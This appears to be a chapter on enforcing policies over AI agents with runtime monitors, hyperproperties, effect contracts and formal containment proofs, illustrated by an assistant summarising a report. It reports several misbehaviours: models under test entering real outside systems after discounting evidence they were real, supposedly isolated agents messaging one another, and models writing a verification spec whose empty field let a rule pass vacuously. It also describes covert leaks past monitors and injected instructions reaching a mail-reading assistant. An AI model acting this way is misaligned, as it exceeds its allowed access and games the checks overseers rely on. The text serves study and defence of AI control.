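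Long policies are also harder to check by reading. Dana can read three conditions, but the airline and shop in the customer-service tests had hundreds of lines of rules, and the effects of those rules depend on how they combine. Reading the policy won't show whether the "public" label is on the right pages, either.

The reply works best for standing policies. A company's refund policy may govern thousands of requests, so it can be worth days of review. A policy derived from Dana's task governs only one email, and checking it properly could take longer than writing the email to Lee.

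## What can go wrong when every action is permitted?

Even if the policy for Dana's task contains exactly the rules its author intended, and the monitor applies them correctly, Dana could still get a bad result. Some of the reasons are practical, but one is mathematical and comes from how little information the monitor has when it must allow or deny an action.

### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a program

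Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studies monitors that watch a program's steps and halt the program when its next step would break the policy. Such a monitor knows what has happened so far in one run. It doesn't know what the program will do later, or what it would have done in other circumstances. A policy that the monitor can enforce must therefore meet three conditions:

1. It judges each run on its own, without comparing it with other runs.
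2. Once a run has broken the policy, nothing that happens afterwards can repair it. Otherwise the monitor would have to allow a violation in the hope of a later repair, and the program might stop first.
3. Every bad run breaks the policy after a finite number of steps, so that there is a moment to intervene.

Policies that meet all three are called safety properties, and the usual summary is that "nothing bad ever happens". In symbols, if a run σ breaks policy P, then σ has a finite beginning σ[..i] such that

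for every continuation τ, the run σ[..i]τ also breaks P

Schneider's theorem is that a monitor that only watches and halts can't enforce anything except safety properties.

"Mail nobody but Lee" and "send at most one message" are both safety properties, since a message to Bob or a second message breaks the rule at a definite step. "Lee eventually gets the summary" is not a safety property, because however long the assistant delays, it could still send the summary later. Halting the assistant would prevent it from doing so. The monitor can therefore block messages that break the first two rules, but it can't ensure that Lee gets the summary.

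A monitor can't enforce a deadline such as "Lee gets the summary by noon", even though it is a safety property. Once noon passes without the summary, the failure is permanent, but the monitor can't stop the clock. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, separates the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A monitor can enforce "no logins for three minutes after a failure" because it can block the logins, even though it can't prevent the failure. It can't enforce "every request gets a delivery within three minutes", because the event that breaks this rule is a tick of the clock.

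Schneider also concludes that blocking extra actions never breaks a safety property, and that several monitors running together enforce all of their policies and nothing more.

### Monitors that edit actions

Many real monitors do more than halt a program. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker show that monitors that can also hold back an action or insert one of their own can enforce more than safety properties.

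Suppose every change to the project's shared folder must be followed by an entry in its change log. This isn't a safety property, because a run with a change and no entry breaks the rule only until the entry arrives. A monitor that can only halt the assistant must either forbid all changes or risk leaving one unlogged. An editing monitor can let the assistant work on a private copy, then publish the change and the entry together once both exist, much as databases handle transactions.

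Ligatti and colleagues call the policies this method can enforce "renewal properties". An endless run satisfies such a policy exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do. A program must also be able to check any finite run against the policy, and a run in which nothing happens must be acceptable. "Lee gets the summary" fails the last requirement because Lee gets no summary if the assistant never does anything, and the monitor then has no actions to edit.

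The method also depends on pretending that an action has happened, which doesn't work for email. If the assistant needs Lee's answer before its next step, the monitor can't hold the message back, because Lee can't answer a message that never arrived. Once the message is sent, the monitor can't undo it. Ligatti and colleagues use email as their example of this limit. The limit is a problem for agents because much of their work involves contacting outside services.

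### Why secrecy depends on runs that never happened

Suppose the assistant ends its message to Lee with "Best wishes" if the report's confidential pages mention layoffs and "Kind regards" if they don't. Both messages contain only public text, but if Lee knows the convention, the sign-off reveals whether the pages mention layoffs.

A monitor that observes "Best wishes" has nothing to object to. The leak lies in the difference between this message and the one the assistant would have sent if the confidential pages had been different. Write m(p, c) for the message that results from public pages p and confidential pages c. (Ignore, for now, that a language model may write something different each time.) Dana wants

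m(p, c) = m(p, c′) for all p, c and c′

and a single run shows the message for only one value of c.

Clarkson and Schneider (2009) named conditions like this in *Hyperproperties*. A hyperproperty is a condition on the whole set of runs a system could produce. One classic version of secrecy requires that for every possible run there is another, with all the secret inputs removed, that looks the same to people without clearance. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, surveys languages and methods for checking such conditions, which must all relate several runs to each other. For a language-model agent, this check could mean repeating the task many times with different confidential pages and comparing the messages statistically.

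Blocking actions can also reveal secrets. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, but if the first two options are removed, it always outputs the secret. Similarly, a monitor that stops Dana's message only when the confidential pages mention layoffs would reveal the layoffs to anyone expecting a message.

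In practice, monitors enforce a stricter rule that is a safety property and also guarantees secrecy. Schneider's example is "no sending after reading a file", which a monitor with only two states can enforce. FORGE's rules about secret data use the same idea, so they block some harmless messages. For Dana, the better solution is probably to have the second agent write the summary without access to the confidential pages. Then c can't affect the text, provided that the assistant's instructions to the second agent don't depend on c.

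### Harm inside an allowed message

Suppose the report's public pages state that testing finished in March and that two of the nine tests failed. The summary mentions only that testing finished in March. Lee takes this as good news and approves the product's release.

"Never send Lee a misleading summary" is a safety property, since a misleading message breaks it at a definite step. Schneider's theorem therefore doesn't rule out a monitor that enforces it. But the monitor would need a test for "misleading", and nobody has a program that reliably provides one. A rule that the summary may only quote the report wouldn't help, because a summary made entirely of quotations can still mislead by leaving things out. Dana could approve the final text, which works if Dana reads the report closely enough to notice what is missing.

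Lee may also have an assistant that reads incoming mail. If the public pages contain a planted instruction and the summary quotes it, Dana's monitor will allow it because it is public text addressed to Lee. If Lee's assistant follows the instruction, any damage happens in Lee's organization, under a policy that Dana's organization doesn't control.

### Allowed steps that add up to harm

Suppose the project's total cost and its equipment and travel costs are public, but the salary bill is confidential. On Monday, Dana's assistant sends Lee a summary with the total, 500,000 euros. On Thursday, Bob's agent sends Lee the equipment and travel costs, 380,000 euros altogether. Lee can now work out the salary bill by subtraction.

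A monitor could enforce the rule "whoever has received the total may not receive the other costs" only if somebody thought of that combination beforehand and the monitor has a record of both messages. If each agent has its own monitor, the two monitors together enforce only their separate policies. Numerical limits have the same weakness. For example, nobody adds up Prakash's token budgets across agents.

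Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on authorization for agents and name limits on combined actions and enforcement while the agent is running as the two main remaining gaps. Zhou and Zhang explain why standard methods from distributed computing don't fully close the first gap. A shared record of requests can catch a plain retry, but an agent that gets no answer may change its plan instead of repeating the request. If the mail tool times out, Dana's assistant might share the summary with Lee through a file link. That looks like a new request because it goes to a different tool, so Lee may get the summary twice even though the assistant stayed within each tool's limit.

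### Tools that do more than their descriptions say

Suppose the second agent uses a summarizing tool that runs on the organization's own machines. An update then makes the tool send each text to another company's server for processing. The tool's name and arguments stay the same, so the monitor still approves "summarize this report", and the report leaves the organization before anyone tries to send an email.

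Schneider saw this problem in the rule against sending after reading, which works only if its definition of "send" covers every way of sending, including those "buried deep within the bowels of the target". Zhou and Zhang propose that each tool come with an effect contract, which lists the resources the tool may access, the data it may pass on, who may receive them, and what it may change. The monitor would compare the contract with the policy before allowing a call. The contract has to be accurate, because listing too much blocks useful work and leaving something out gives false assurance.

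Keeping the contracts accurate is the hard part. When people can inspect the software, they can analyze its code to find possible effects and compare versions to find new ones. With an outside service, they can make trial calls in an isolated environment and watch what data go out, but they mostly have to rely on the provider's description. The number of tools adds to the difficulty. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 in public collections for a single standard, the Model Context Protocol, all created between November 2024 and February 2026.

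### Permissions that outlast their reasons

On Monday, Dana authorizes one message to Lee, who is advising on the project, and the permission lasts until Friday. On Wednesday, Lee takes a job with a competitor and keeps the same address. The permission is still valid, and it doesn't record why Dana gave it.

If Dana hears the news and withdraws the permission, the effect depends on how far the work has got. Zhou and Zhang's analysis gives roughly this picture:

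| State of the work | What withdrawing permission achieves |
|---|---|
| No agent has opened the report | The store can refuse access |
| An agent has stored a copy or a draft | Nothing, unless a separate control covers the stored text |
| The mail service has accepted the message | Nothing, unless the mail service can cancel it |
| Lee has received the message | Nothing |

He and Yu tie an approval to the evidence behind it. Each piece of evidence has a maximum age, and the approval expires when the first piece does:

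expiry ≤ the earliest (time of observation + maximum age)

If somebody confirmed Lee's role at 9:00 and that confirmation is valid for an hour, the approval expires at 10:00, even if the summary's label is valid all day. The gateway can also recheck some conditions just before it sends the message, but it needs the mail service's help to protect against changes after that. These measures help Dana only if the policy lists "Lee is still an adviser" as a condition.

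### Actions that never reach the monitor

In these cases, the monitor at least had a chance to check something. Complete mediation is the assumption that no important action bypasses the monitor, and several incidents in 2026 showed that developers can wrongly believe it holds.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Their instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide their actions, but judged that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google also confirmed that models under test had entered real companies' systems. In the Hugging Face case, the evaluator METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents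 had been exchanging messages.

These incidents show that people at some of the most experienced developers were wrong about where the boundary was, though there are too few incidents to give a failure rate. A perfect policy at the supposed boundary would not have affected an action that didn't cross it. Dana's organization could have the same problem on a small scale if the second agent runs code on a machine that everyone believes is offline. The sensible precaution is to test from inside that machine, before the agent starts work, whether it can reach anything outside.

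### Measuring what could still happen

Ordinary tests would miss many of these faults because they record only what an agent did. Suppose the assistant holds a credential that lets it mail anyone in a 200-person address book, although the policy allows only Lee. If it writes only to Lee in a hundred test runs, the tests will show no violations, even though it could still mail the other 199 people.

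Zhou and Zhang therefore argue that an evaluation should also measure

effects the controls allow − effects the policy allows

which here is 199 recipients. They propose test environments that record every access, transfer and outside action, and that deliberately cause trouble by changing permissions halfway through, delaying answers, or having two agents act at once. Each task would come with an explicit statement of what the agent may do, so that any permitted way of finishing the job counts as correct. The tests would then count forbidden actions that succeeded, permitted plans that the monitor refused, and forbidden effects that remained possible.

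They also want evaluators to compare plans. An agent could summarize the report on a local machine or send it to an outside service. If the agent chooses the outside service, its plan requires permission to disclose the report, so a test that takes the plan as given would find nothing excessive. Comparing it with the local plan shows that the task didn't require disclosure.

This measure captures differences between the policy and the controls. A system whose policy permits something terrible can still score zero, so the measure can't replace an assessment of the permitted actions.

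### Do narrow permissions limit the worst case?

Supporters of access control have a good reply to much of this. They argue that nobody needs to know what an agent intends if its permissions are so narrow that even the worst use of them is tolerable.

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) turn the first part of this argument into a proof. They verify the framework, the software that carries out a model's actions, and treat the model as a source of arbitrary actions. The proof must cover every action the framework's interface can express, so it needs no assumption about the model's training, ability or goals.

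It works by comparing two descriptions of the framework. One is a simple abstract model, and the other describes how the framework actually operates. The proof establishes that:

1. in the abstract model, every step obeys the policy, whatever sequence of actions arrives;
2. both descriptions start in matching states;
3. from matching states, each step of the detailed description matches an abstract step with the same action, and leads to matching states again;
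4. if the abstract step obeys the policy, so does the detailed one.

By induction, every step therefore obeys the policy, however long the run. Moon and Varshney applied this to PocketFlow, a very small agent framework, and checked the proof with Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Their policy lets the agent read files only in one folder, call only listed tools, and take only a limited number of steps.

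To get from this theorem to a limit on harm, one needs three premises:

- **Every outside effect passes through the verified software.** FORGE needs complete mediation for the same reason, and the 2026 incidents show that it can fail.
- **The policy forbids what it should.** Moon and Varshney count the policy among the things one has to trust.
- **Every permitted sequence of actions is tolerable, even if an enemy chooses it.**

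The last premise receives the least attention. If E is the set of permitted sequences and H(e) is the harm that sequence e would do, the worst case is

max H(e), for e in E

The proof shows that the agent can't get outside E, but it doesn't provide any value for H.

Sometimes H is easy to bound. If a customer-service agent can only issue refunds, at most 100 a day and each of up to 50 dollars, it can't lose more than 5,000 dollars a day, whatever its goals or abilities. If Dana has read three summaries and the assistant may only send one of them to Lee, once, the worst outcome is that Lee gets the least useful one, or nothing.

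The argument fails when the assistant writes the text. Ten pages of free text can contain all kinds of falsehoods, and nobody can say what the worst of them would lead Lee to do. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation from their guarantee for this reason. They also warn that if an interface lets the agent run arbitrary commands, the guarantee is no stronger than the limits on those commands. So the argument holds for short lists of actions with known and limited consequences, but people want agents largely for writing and programming, where the consequences are open-ended.

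Moon and Varshney stress that their guarantee doesn't weaken as models improve, which is true because E stays the same. But a stronger agent is more likely to find the most harmful sequence in E, which a weak agent might never find. An organization that was really protected by its agent's lack of skill will lose that protection as the agent improves, even if its permissions don't change.

### Proving limits on effects

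The obvious next step is to prove something about H, that is, about what actions do in the world. In 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed building AI systems that come with machine-checkable proofs that they meet human requirements. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, with Tegmark and Omohundro among them, describe a family of such approaches with three components:

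- a **world model**, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world;
- a **safety specification**, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a **verifier**, which produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that others can check.

In the simplest case, the verifier must show for an action a that

every outcome the world model allows after a satisfies the specification

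An authorization logic, by comparison, proves only that Dana permitted the message. The contracts of Ciliberto and colleagues are a small example of the wider approach, because each tool's model predicts what a call may change.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't give enough confidence in very capable systems, because testers may miss a failure that an adversary finds, and a system may behave differently when it detects a test. They note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory helped bring the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

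The main objection is that nobody has an adequate world model or is likely to get one. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, a verifier would need accurate data about the present state of the world. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that using a world model just replaces the original problem with that of showing that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather work out directly what could go wrong. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by a co-author of the position paper, treats these two critiques as the most substantive.

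One commenter on Dickson's essay replied that physicists do have a complete formal theory of everyday matter, and that engineers can design systems to be verifiable instead of trying to verify existing ones. The second point seems stronger than the first. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves note that a perfect theory of physics wouldn't reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells.

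They answer the objection in several other ways. A world model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof about n steps should hold in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 0.1%, this gives 98% for 20 steps but only 37% for 1,000, so long tasks need extremely accurate models. Somebody also has to justify the value of ε, which is Hatfield-Dodds's point again.

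Another answer is that an AI system could endanger humanity only by reliably carrying out complicated plans, which would show that accurate models of the world are possible. That may be so, but the accurate model might exist only inside the AI, in a form nobody can check. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both accurate and understandable. They suggest listing a range of things each person might do and proving safety for all of them. This approach is sound but can be very restrictive. For example, if the model allows that Lee might forward any message to a competitor, no message to Lee can satisfy a specification that forbids such forwarding.

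Their most general answer is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that building a world model at least means writing them down. This is a fair point against anyone who thinks testing avoids such assumptions, but it doesn't show that writing them down in mathematics is worth the effort when the most important ones concern people.

Since then, most work has addressed narrower settings. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that existing methods couldn't give strong assurance about the behaviour of the most advanced systems. It listed AI-written code, the software around a model, and containment measures as things researchers might verify instead. Moon and Varshney's proof about PocketFlow is an example of containment work. In He and Yu's definition, an action on computer infrastructure is safe if every state that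 could follow it in their model still meets the required conditions. They state that physical safety also requires true evidence and an adequate model of the environment.

Writing the proofs may no longer be the main obstacle. Moon and Varshney had Claude models write the specifications and proofs for two small PocketFlow agents, and Dafny accepted all the final proofs, taking at most 2.5 seconds for each path through the program. But one agent used data that wasn't in the standard template for safety rules. When the models could read the agent's code, they left the template's own field empty. The rule about that field then held in every run because the field was always empty. The specification passed all three of the researchers' quality checks, but the agent's actual effects went unmonitored.
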